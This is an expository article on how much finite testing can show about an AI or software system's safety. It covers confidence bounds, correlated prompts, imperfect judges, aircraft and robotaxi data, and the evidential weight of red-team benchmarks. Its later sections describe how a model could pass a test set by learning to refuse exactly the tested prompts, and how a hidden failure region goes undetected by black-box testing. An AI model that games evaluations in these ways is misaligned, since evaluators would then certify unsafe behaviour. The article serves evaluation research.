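# Limits on the safety guarantees that finite testing of AI systems can give

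## What testing can be asked to show

Testing an AI system for safety means giving it inputs, watching what it does and deciding whether each result is acceptable. A developer might put several thousand dangerous requests to a chatbot and count the replies that would help a criminal, or run a car's control software through simulated junctions and count the collisions. The developer then knows how the system behaved on those inputs, but a regulator or customer usually wants to know how it will behave on all the others, and there are far too many to try. Statisticians and software engineers have long studied how much a finite set of tests can establish about untested inputs, and the answer depends a good deal on what one wants to conclude.

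### The terms

The *input space* is the set of all inputs a system could receive. For a chatbot, one input is the whole conversation before a reply. For a driving system, it is a traffic situation, including the weather and other vehicles. The *failure region*, F, is the set of inputs on which the system behaves unsafely. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe reply one time and an unsafe one the next. The simplest way to handle this is to count the random draw as part of the input. One safe reply to a prompt therefore doesn't rule out unsafe replies to the same prompt.

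The *judge*, which can be a person, a written rule or another model, decides which outputs are unsafe. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) includes the judge in its formal theory of testing. The tester draws an item, the system produces a raw output, and the judge turns the two into a response such as pass or fail. The tester sees only this response, so every figure from testing concerns failures that the judge recognises. If the judge reliably passes a certain kind of harmful answer, more tests will not reveal it.

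The *deployment distribution*, P, gives the probability of each input occurring in use, and the *test distribution*, Q, gives its probability of occurring in testing. Software testers call P the operational profile. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution lies in F. When P and Q differ, the failure rate in use, p_P = P(F), may differ from the failure rate in testing, p_Q = Q(F). A closely related quantity in learning theory is the generalisation error, which *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues, 2024) defines as the probability that a model mislabels a randomly drawn example. The number of tests is n, and a *clean run* is a series of tests in which no failure appears.

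A *black-box* tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while a *white-box* tester can also inspect its internals. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) make the same distinction for ordinary programs in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*. An *adaptive* tester chooses each input based on earlier results, for example by rewording a refused request until a chatbot answers it. Wu and colleagues study a tester who is both adaptive and black-box. This tester can ask anything in any order but cannot inspect the model's internals or change it.

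### Three claims

Passing safety tests might support the claim that a system's failures are rare on average, that they are rare in every setting of use, or that it has none. People easily confuse these claims. Suppose an assistant receives one percent of its requests in one language, fails on half of those, and never fails in any other language. Its average failure rate is half a percent, which most people would call rare, but failures are not rare for speakers of that language. If an assistant instead fails on exactly one prompt, which hardly anybody ever sends, its failures are rare on average and in every setting, but the claim that it has none is still false.

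A system with no failing input has a failure rate of zero in every setting, and a system with a low failure rate in every setting has a low average rate, because the average is a weighted mean of the rates in the settings. The reverse implications do not hold. The three claims also need different evidence. For the average, the tester only needs to sample inputs as they occur in use. For every setting, the tester needs either a sample from each one or some knowledge of how the settings overlap. For the absence of failures, the tester has to try every input or give a reason why the untried inputs must behave like the tried ones.

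### The number of prompts, and why it is not the risk

No one can test a language model on every possible prompt. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a prompt allows 10^5 choices, so there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 prompts of exactly 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. A tester who ran a billion tests every second for a billion years would run about 3 × 10^25 tests, which would cover less than 10^-474 of those prompts. Real conversations run much longer than 100 tokens, so the number of possible inputs is even larger.

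For the average claim, the share of the input space is close to irrelevant, because it counts every prompt once, whereas risk weights each prompt by how often it occurs. Nearly all of the 10^500 prompts are strings of unrelated tokens that no user will ever type. A chatbot that misbehaved only on those prompts would fail on almost the entire input space but almost never in use. If a chatbot instead misbehaved on a single prompt, and that prompt was a popular app's template that made up one in every hundred requests to the chatbot, its failure rate would be one percent even though it failed on only 10^-500 of the input space.

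Random sampling estimates the second kind of quantity directly. A tester draws n inputs independently from P and records 1 for each failure and 0 for each pass. Each entry has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of the n entries has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true failure rate of one percent and 10,000 tests, that standard deviation is about a tenth of a percentage point. It does not depend on the size of the input space, which could even be infinite. The tests do not cover the space, but if the failing inputs together had a large probability, random draws would keep landing among them. As Wu and colleagues point out, the argument depends only on independent sampling, not on how the model works inside.

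The tester can use such a sample to compute an *upper confidence bound* on the failure rate. This is a number U, calculated by a rule that gives a value below the true rate in at most a fraction alpha of repetitions; alpha = 0.05 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, U is about one in a thousand at that confidence level. The *residual risk* is the probability of failure that remains possible after testing, and it is above zero even if the system passes every test.

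The distribution P is the weak point. Zhu and colleagues call random testing representative when its distribution matches the program's actual operation, and nonrepresentative when it uses another, such as a uniform one. A tester who drew uniformly from the 10^500 prompts would test only gibberish, and the resulting bound would be valid but irrelevant to actual use. More realistically, a tester who samples only English prompts gets no evidence from them about requests in other languages. If those requests make up a fifth of use, the *coverage gap*, meaning the part of the input space about which the tests give no evidence, is one fifth. The gap is measured by its probability in use, regardless of how many prompts it contains. Walkinshaw and colleagues note that reliability figures for ordinary software also assume an accurate operational profile.

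### Lower bounds

A claim about every setting takes more tests to support than a claim about one. Wu and colleagues model the settings as m environments, each with its own distribution of inputs, and require the tester to estimate the failure rate in all of them at once, each to within an error ε. They prove that for some families of m environments, any method needs on the order of m/ε² tests. If ε is one percentage point and constant factors are ignored, that is about 10,000 tests for one setting and ten million for a thousand.

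To prove this, let each environment consist of a single input, on which the system fails at random with probability either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, chosen by a separate coin toss for each environment. Results in one environment then give no information about any other. An estimate accurate to within ε reveals which probability was chosen. If n tests are spread over m environments, even adaptively, at least one environment receives no more than n/m of them on average. Telling the two probabilities apart takes on the order of 1/ε² tests, so n/m must be at least that large. Estimating only the worst of the m failure rates does not help, since the tester does not know in advance which environment is the worst.

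Estimating a failure rate takes the most tests when the rate is near one half, and nobody would deploy a safety-critical system that failed that often. Rare failures take fewer tests per setting, but that number is still multiplied by m, the number of settings, as long as the settings have nothing in common. When settings overlap, a test in one also counts for another, and Wu and colleagues show that far fewer tests can then be enough.

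Their result is a *lower bound*, a proof that every testing method of a given kind needs at least a certain number of tests or makes at least a certain error. Unlike an upper confidence bound, which is calculated from one system's test results, a lower bound is a theorem about methods, and one can prove it before running any tests. It doesn't establish how many tests are enough. Walkinshaw and colleagues raise this problem with an earlier lower bound on the number of random tests needed to exercise every part of a program. They point out that the true number could be much higher, and that a practitioner would rather have an upper bound, a number of tests that will exercise every part with a stated probability. Their criticism is fair for someone planning a test campaign, but the lower bound is the one that matters for the question of what testing cannot do.

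### No failing input at all

One failing input refutes the strongest claim, but no number of passes seems to confirm it. In the best-known statement of this asymmetry, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that one can use program testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

Dijkstra offered his remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence as a corollary to an argument about hardware. His university had a machine that multiplied two 27-bit integers. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he calculated that trying all 2^54 multiplications at 2^14 per second would take 2^40 seconds, which he rounded to 30,000 years. (At a billion per second it would take about seven months, so testing every case is now more or less feasible for the multiplier, but faster hardware will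 not make it feasible for 10^500 prompts.) Dijkstra argued that as long as one treats the multiplier as a black box, one can only sample its cases, and sampling may miss whole classes of critical ones. The popular version of the remark leaves out the condition about the black box. He concluded that programmers should stop treating programs as black boxes and build them so that someone can reason from their structure to the cases nobody tried.

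Dijkstra's *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) goes further and calls random sampling "hopelessly inadequate", because even vigorous testing covers a negligible fraction of the possible cases. This is right if the aim is to show that a program has no bugs, but it does not follow if the aim is to show that the program rarely fails in use, since, as already explained, a fraction of the cases is not a probability. Dijkstra noticed that the multiplier would perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its entire working life, but he replied that nobody knows in advance which ones, and that a programmer who writes "the product" without thinking of particular numbers is relying on all of them. That explains why one would want full correctness, particularly in a part on which much else depends. He noted that if a program has N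 components and each is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of something like p^N, which is about 37 percent for a thousand components at 99.9 percent each. These arguments do not show that sampling fails to measure an average failure rate. His worry about critical cases has more force, because a kind of input that is very rare but disastrous barely changes that average.

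Five years later, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that properly structured tests can in principle show the absence of errors, provided the criterion used to select them has two properties, which Zhu and colleagues set out. A criterion is *reliable* if all test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that a program that passes one of them passes every other. It is *valid* if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it. To see why these conditions suffice, suppose a program contains an error but passes a test set that satisfies the criterion. Validity implies that another such set reveals the error, but reliability implies that the program passes every such set. This is a contradiction, so the program contains no error.

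It is hard to know that a criterion has these properties. For example, a program that should square a number might double it instead. The input 2 executes every statement and gives the right answer, 4, but the input 3 also executes every statement and gives 6, which is wrong. "Execute every statement" is therefore not reliable for this program. Goodenough and Gerhart used other examples to show that covering all statements, or even all paths through a program, is usually not enough. Reliability is easy to achieve alone but hard to combine with validity. The criterion "test only the input 2" is reliable for the doubling program because the program always passes, but it never reveals the error. Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion is reliable, valid or both. If a criterion is not valid, no test set it permits reveals the error, so all the permitted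 sets pass and the criterion is reliable.

According to Zhu and colleagues, William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion satisfies both requirements. This means that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and work out a finite test set whose success guarantees correctness, even though such a set always exists. If the program is correct, any input will do, and if it is not, one failing input will do.

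*Solving Problems with Finite Test Sets* (Calude, Jurgensen and Legg, 2000) gives a short proof that there is no general way to compute the finite test set, even though it exists. Take any computer program and consider the statement "it has not stopped after n steps". This is easy to test for a particular n by running the program for n steps. The statement holds for every n exactly when the program runs for ever. If a general procedure could calculate how many values of n one has to test before being sure of all of them, one could run those tests and find out whether any given program ever stops. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it.

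This applies less clearly to neural networks than the frequent quotation of Dijkstra suggests. Howden's result concerns arbitrary programs, and a tester who knows more about the program can do better. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification*, a 1976 technical report from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proves that finitely many test points settle whether two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite set of programs. It also bounds the expected number of points by the logarithm of the set's size, though the worst case may require more. Networks of a fixed design, with weights stored to a fixed precision, form a finite set. A language model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens also has a finite input space. Its complete test set can be computed by listing every possible input with every possible random draw, but the length of that list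 is an obstacle to testing.

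## What a series of tests without a failure establishes

### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from Q and the system passes on every one. If the system's failure rate is p, it passes each test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper confidence bound, U, is the failure rate at which the probability of passing all n tests is 5 percent. Solving (1 − U)^n = 0.05 gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A system with a failure rate above U would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing every test, so this method sets the bound below the true failure rate in at most 5 percent of test series.

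When U is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − U is close to −U, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so U is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented it to medical readers in 1983, because doctors have the same problem when a drug harms nobody in a trial. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The rule of three gives a bound of one in a thousand on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests. If people use the system a billion times a day, a failure rate that high would mean a million failures a day. The true number may be zero, but a system that failed a million times a day would still pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, equal to three days of actual use.

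The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate lies below the bound, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the system before testing it.

When some tests fail, the tester can use the Clopper-Pearson method, which generalises the same idea. If k of the n tests fail, U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have had a 5 percent chance. For large n this is about 4.7/n for one failure, 6.3/n for two and 7.8/n for three, so one failure in 3,000 tests raises the bound from one in 1,000 to about one in 630. (Some publications give a two-sided interval, which splits the 5 percent between its two ends. The upper end for a clean run is then about 3.7/n.)

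### Related tests

Multiplying n probabilities together is valid only if the tests are independent. Test writers often start from a template and paraphrase it many times, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others too. Suppose the tests come in clusters of m, and any two results in a cluster have correlation ρ. The variance of a cluster's total is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tests, because it includes m(m − 1) covariances as well as the m variances. Statisticians call this factor the *design effect* and divide n by it to get an effective sample size. With clusters of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 3,000 tests count as about 880 and the bound rises to roughly one in 290.

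In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the research labs of the software-security company APIsec, Kaur (2026) warns that this correction concerns variance and is only a rough guide to the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. For the same clusters, when failures are rare, this model reduces the effective sample size to about 49 percent of the nominal size. The bound is then about one in 500, so one in a thousand is too low on either calculation.

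A run without failures gives no information about ρ, because all the results are the same and can't show whether failures tend to cluster. The tester has to take the correlation from an earlier version or another model, or assume the worst. In the worst case, every cluster passes or fails as a whole, so the 3,000 tests count as only 120 and the bound is about one in 40.

Sampling several responses to one prompt has a similar effect. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the two-sided 95 percent interval for the failure rate is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Users receive responses, so the failure rate per response is the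 one that matters to them, but readers cannot calculate it from the card.

### Judges, patches and reused tests

A judge may also miss failures. If it recognises a fraction s of them, the tester sees failures at the rate sp, so a clean run shows only that sp is below 3/n, which means p is below 3/(sn). If the bound would be one in 1,000 with a judge that misses nothing, it rises to one in 800 with a judge that recognises 80 percent of failures, and to one in 100 with a judge that recognises 10 percent. False alarms don't affect the bound, because a clean run contains none.

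To estimate s, the tester can give the judge replies that experts have already found harmful. If the judge catches all 100 of 100 such replies, it could still miss up to 3 percent of harmful replies, by the rule of three. More seriously, the 100 replies have to resemble the failures this system would produce, and after a run without failures the tester has no examples of those.

Developers often change a system after testing it, and the bound applies only to the version they tested. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see running the repaired program for a long time without a failure as the only way to become confident that this has not happened. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*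 (2021) likewise requires that tests offered to support a reliability claim use the same version of the software. A small patch may well change the system very little, but the earlier tests provide no evidence of this.

Suppose a developer builds twenty candidate models, each of which fails once in a thousand uses. The developer runs 3,000 fresh tests on each and releases one that passes them all. Each candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing every test, so the chance that at least one does is about 64 percent. The developer would then quote a 95 percent upper bound on the released model's failure rate of just under one in a thousand, which is below the true rate. A 95 percent bound should be too low at most one time in twenty, but this procedure produces one that is too low far more often.

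A developer who counts the attempts can correct for them by dividing alpha by twenty. This makes the total chance of such an error at most 5 percent and raises the number of tests per candidate from 3,000 to about 6,000. The correction also works when all twenty candidates face the same prompts, as long as nobody used those prompts to build the candidates. If developers train a model on the prompts it failed, the correction no longer works and they need new tests, because the model could learn to refuse exactly those prompts and pass the whole set, whatever its failure rate elsewhere.

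### Aircraft software

Even when all the assumptions hold, very low failure rates take an enormous amount of testing. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement typical of flight control, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to one failure in about 10^10 hours of operation. The two authors, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a test would run on average before the first failure:

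| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such expensive systems. The waiting times are averages, not confidence bounds. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than required takes three times as long without any failure, or about 340 years with 10,000 copies.

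A developer would normally repair faults during testing and try to predict the final version's reliability from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. For a system that processes ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developer would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years because the bugs that remain hardly ever cause a failure.

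Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. The total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure after 40 failures, and about 70 times after 130 failures. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of execution.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they receive inputs in use, because the testing needed depends on the number of inputs the system has to handle. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to a first failure at the required rate is only 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight-control software cannot be slowed down to make it easier to test.

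Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at the required limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a much looser requirement for each would be hard to justify.

They also asked what a test without failures implies about the future. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* distribution describes beliefs about the unknown failure rate λ before the test, and the results are used to update it. With a prior spread evenly over all values of λ, the beliefs after t₀ hours without a failure have density t₀e^(−λt₀). A system with rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over λ gives t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of surviving another million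 is about one in a thousand. Even odds of surviving 10^9 hours would require first observing 10^9 hours without a failure.

### Driverless cars

Road deaths are rare per mile, so driverless cars face a milder version of the same problem. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used human drivers as the benchmark. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from their study that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that their death rate is no higher than this. That distance is 3 divided by the human rate. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

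Driverless cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have now covered almost exactly that distance. Waymo's published figures for five metropolitan areas add up to 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. About 50 million of those miles were driven between April and June, so the fleet must have passed 275 million in July.

That doesn't complete the test RAND described, which requires a run without deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Arizona, describes one death in the federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, which drove off. The death counts even if Waymo was not to blame, because the human benchmark also includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is about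 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, still above the human rate of 1.09. Bringing it below that rate would take a total of about 435 million miles with no further death, and more if there were other deaths before June 2025. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 expected crashes and three actual ones. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for three events is about 7.8, so at 95 percent confidence Waymo's rate is no more than about 13 percent of the human benchmark. Waymo also reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes,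 and chance can't plausibly explain either difference.

A wrong benchmark could account for part of the improvement. Waymo estimates the human rate from police reports and, as Clubic explains, applies a 32 percent correction to injury crashes because people do not report all of them. But outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found a similar improvement when they studied 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for humans. Given these figures, I expect few readers to dispute the average improvement.

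The low average rates conceal differences between places. According to Clubic, the institute found a crash rate in Austin 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that California banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, while service on surface streets continued. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, complains that aggregate safety figures can make unusual cases seem less important.

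The software also changes. Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, defends RAND's conclusion but says it holds only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Waymo filed two software recalls in November 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says appear to cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had started sending out new software for it in mid-September. All the miles in the June figures were driven before that update. The update probably made the cars safer, but the mileage alone can't establish that.

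### How much a clean red-team evaluation should change one's mind

Developers of language models use *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful output, as evidence that a model is safe to release. Kaur measures how strong that evidence is by comparing the hypothesis that the model has an unacceptable failure rate p_u with the hypothesis that it has an acceptable rate p_s. The *likelihood ratio* of n tests without a failure is the probability of that result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the tests, so a ratio near 1 barely changes the odds.

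A test run without failures is better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. AdvBench, for example, is a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests is 0.77 times as likely to pass all 520 as one that fails once in 2,000. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before a clean run would still give the higher rate a probability of 44 percent afterward. If the rates are instead 1 percent and half a percent, the ratio is about 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7 percent.

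Kaur calculates how many tests this takes. If the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable rate, p_u, then at a p_u of 1 percent it takes 138 clean tests to halve the odds that the model is unsafe and 458 to divide them by ten. (The first version of the paper gave 457, which is one too few.) The number of tests needed grows in proportion to 1/p_u. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100. That takes 915 tests at a p_u of 1 percent and 92,097 at one in 10,000. Recomputing these figures gives the same results.

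If evaluators can run at most N tests, there is a failure rate below which a run without failures cannot provide enough evidence. For halving the odds, Kaur approximates this boundary as 0.69/(N/2). If N is 100,000, the boundary is 1.4 × 10^-5, or about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms rarer than this, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. A developer who could run ten million independent tests would lower the boundary a hundredfold. The choice of acceptable rate matters much less, because comparing p_u with zero instead of with half of p_u would only halve the boundary. A stricter judge that also counts borderline replies will record more failures, which can lift a category of harm above the boundary.

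Kaur finds that with 520 prompts and a failure rate of 1 percent, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. The abstract describes the clean run as "outweighing a single reproduced failure". This result is easy to misread because, as Kaur acknowledges later, the single failure is also evidence for a lower failure rate. A model with a 1 percent failure rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate should fail between two and three times. The failure counts against the model and the clean run still carries more weight only when p_u, the higher of the two rates, is between about 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

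Kaur then audits eight evaluation suites, each with between 250 and 2,100 items. The table shows the chance that a model with a given failure rate would pass every item, for two of these suite sizes and two larger ones.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
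| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | below 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 tests, enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate is 1 percent. None has the 2,995 tests needed for the same chance if the rate is one in 1,000. If a model gives no harmful replies to 520 prompts, its failure rate could still be as high as one in 174, at 95 percent confidence. With 2,100 prompts, that limit falls to one in 701.

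Comparing two models is harder. If one fails 1 percent of the time and the other half as often, AdvBench has a 22.6 percent chance of detecting the difference, and even the largest suite has only a 59.3 percent chance. An 80 percent chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed these failure rates, so the audit assesses the size of the suites, not any model's behaviour. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts, for example, test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The calculations do not cover whether the prompts resemble real use, which Kaur examines separately.

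A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, about the same as after 4,400 clean prompts in the one-in-1,000 case. If the campaign would also break 85 percent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a failure informative. Testers need to know both rates, and measuring the first requires a model already known to be unsafe. Kaur also insists that a campaign of a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, counts as one trial, not a hundred.

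Few developers publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. In nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact number of tests, and none with the information needed to correct for related prompts.

### Prior evidence about the design

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have built it from proven parts or kept its design simple. The rule of three ignores this knowledge, but a Bayesian can include it in the prior. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, argue that it could greatly reduce the number of test miles needed if a car's design justifies strong expectations of safety.

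Nobody has beliefs detailed enough to supply a full prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. Suppose one assessor spreads belief evenly over all failure rates from zero to one, while another spreads it evenly on a logarithmic scale from one in a billion to one. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the first assessor gives a probability of 0.3 percent to a failure rate below one in a million, and the second gives it 57 percent. Both could claim to have started out neutral. The tests can't settle their disagreement, because a system that fails once in a million uses and one that fails once in a billion would both almost certainly pass.

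Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* to deal with this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the prior consistent with them that gives the least favourable result. Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at most an engineering goal ε, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is at most a higher rate b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε, where a run without failures is least likely among rates up to ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where such a run is most likely among rates above b.

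After n clean tests, the odds that the failure rate is at most b are then about θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(b − ε)). Being 95 percent sure means odds of 19 to 1, so the assessor needs about ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(b − ε) clean tests. The human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles can serve as b, with ε a hundredth of that:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence |
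|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 94 percent | 18 million |

An assessor who starts out 50 percent confident in the conclusion needs almost exactly as many miles as RAND calculated without a prior. One who starts at 90 percent needs a quarter as many. One who starts at 94 percent needs few miles, but already has nearly all the confidence that the testing is meant to provide. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes the same effect and concludes that relatively high prior confidence could make the amount of testing feasible.

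The 90 percent itself needs a source. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a developer's track record could supply such a figure, and were sceptical. Suppose a company has used the same development method n times and succeeded every time. With a uniform prior over the method's success rate, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, close to the 90 percent in the table. But for ultra-reliable software, a success means a product that achieved something like 10^-9 failures per hour, and few products have run long enough for anyone to know whether they did. The new product also has to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs. They accepted that a good track record and a long failure-free run together justify more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically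 more.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also start from a belief that the system has no faults at all. If an assessor gives this a probability of one half and assumes nothing about the failure rate if there are faults, then after n uses without a failure, the chance of n more is at least 83 percent. Littlewood and Strigini derived 50 percent from their uniform prior. For any longer period, the chance is at least 50 percent. However, the guaranteed probability that the system has no faults never rises above one half, because any faults might be so rare that the system would almost certainly have passed the tests anyway. On these assumptions, testing can strengthen the case for a long period without failures, but the claim that the system has no faults depends entirely on the prior.

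Researchers have since relaxed some of the method's assumptions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for the possibility that one failure makes the next more likely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues that lets an assessor apply evidence from before a software change to the changed software, if there are grounds to think the change was an improvement. It also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation accumulates, so that at each stage it only has to predict a limited period ahead. Early users of such a system take part in the test, and Strigini lists the ethics of shifting risk between current and future users among the questions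 this kind of reasoning raises.

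## Why no choice of tests removes the limit

So far the tester has mostly drawn inputs at random. Choosing tests well, or using earlier results to decide what to try next, can reveal much more about some systems with the same number of tests. But for a black-box tester who knows little about the system in advance, there are proofs that no way of choosing tests always works, and they share one basic argument.

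### Two systems with the same test record

A chatbot that is safe on every input could have a copy that behaves identically except on a certain set of prompts, the *hidden region*, where the copy gives dangerous answers. A tester who never tries a prompt from the hidden region gets the same record from both chatbots, and so has to reach the same verdict on both. That verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe", is wrong about one of them.

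Testing can rule out a hidden failure region only if the tests are sure to hit it, wherever it is. Suppose there are N possible inputs, the system may fail on one of them, and the tester can run n tests. If the tester chooses inputs by deterministic rules, even rules that adapt to earlier results, a system that keeps passing will always be tested on the same n inputs. The tester will miss a failure on any of the other N − n inputs.

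Choosing inputs at random avoids a fixed list but does not remove the limit. Suppose the failing input is also picked at random. Every fixed set of rules then finds it with probability n/N. A tester who uses chance is in effect picking one fixed set of rules at random, so this tester's probability of success, averaged over the N possible positions of the failing input, is also n/N. For at least one position, the probability must be no higher than this average, which for a million tests and a trillion inputs is one in a million.

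This step is an example of *Yao's principle*, which Andrew Yao published in 1977. To prove that every method, including those that use chance, does badly on some case, it is enough to find a random mixture of cases on which every method that doesn't use chance does badly on average. The proof then doesn't have to consider every way a tester could randomise.

### When the tests come from a fixed distribution

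In practice a few tests may land in the hidden region, so the two records are probably, but not certainly, the same. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same result. For the two chatbots, the probabilities differ most for the event "at least one dangerous answer", which never happens with the safe chatbot. If each test has a one in 10,000 chance of landing in the hidden region, and the unsafe chatbot always misbehaves there, it gives at least one dangerous answer in 1,000 tests with probability 1 − 0.9999^1000, so the distance is about 0.095.

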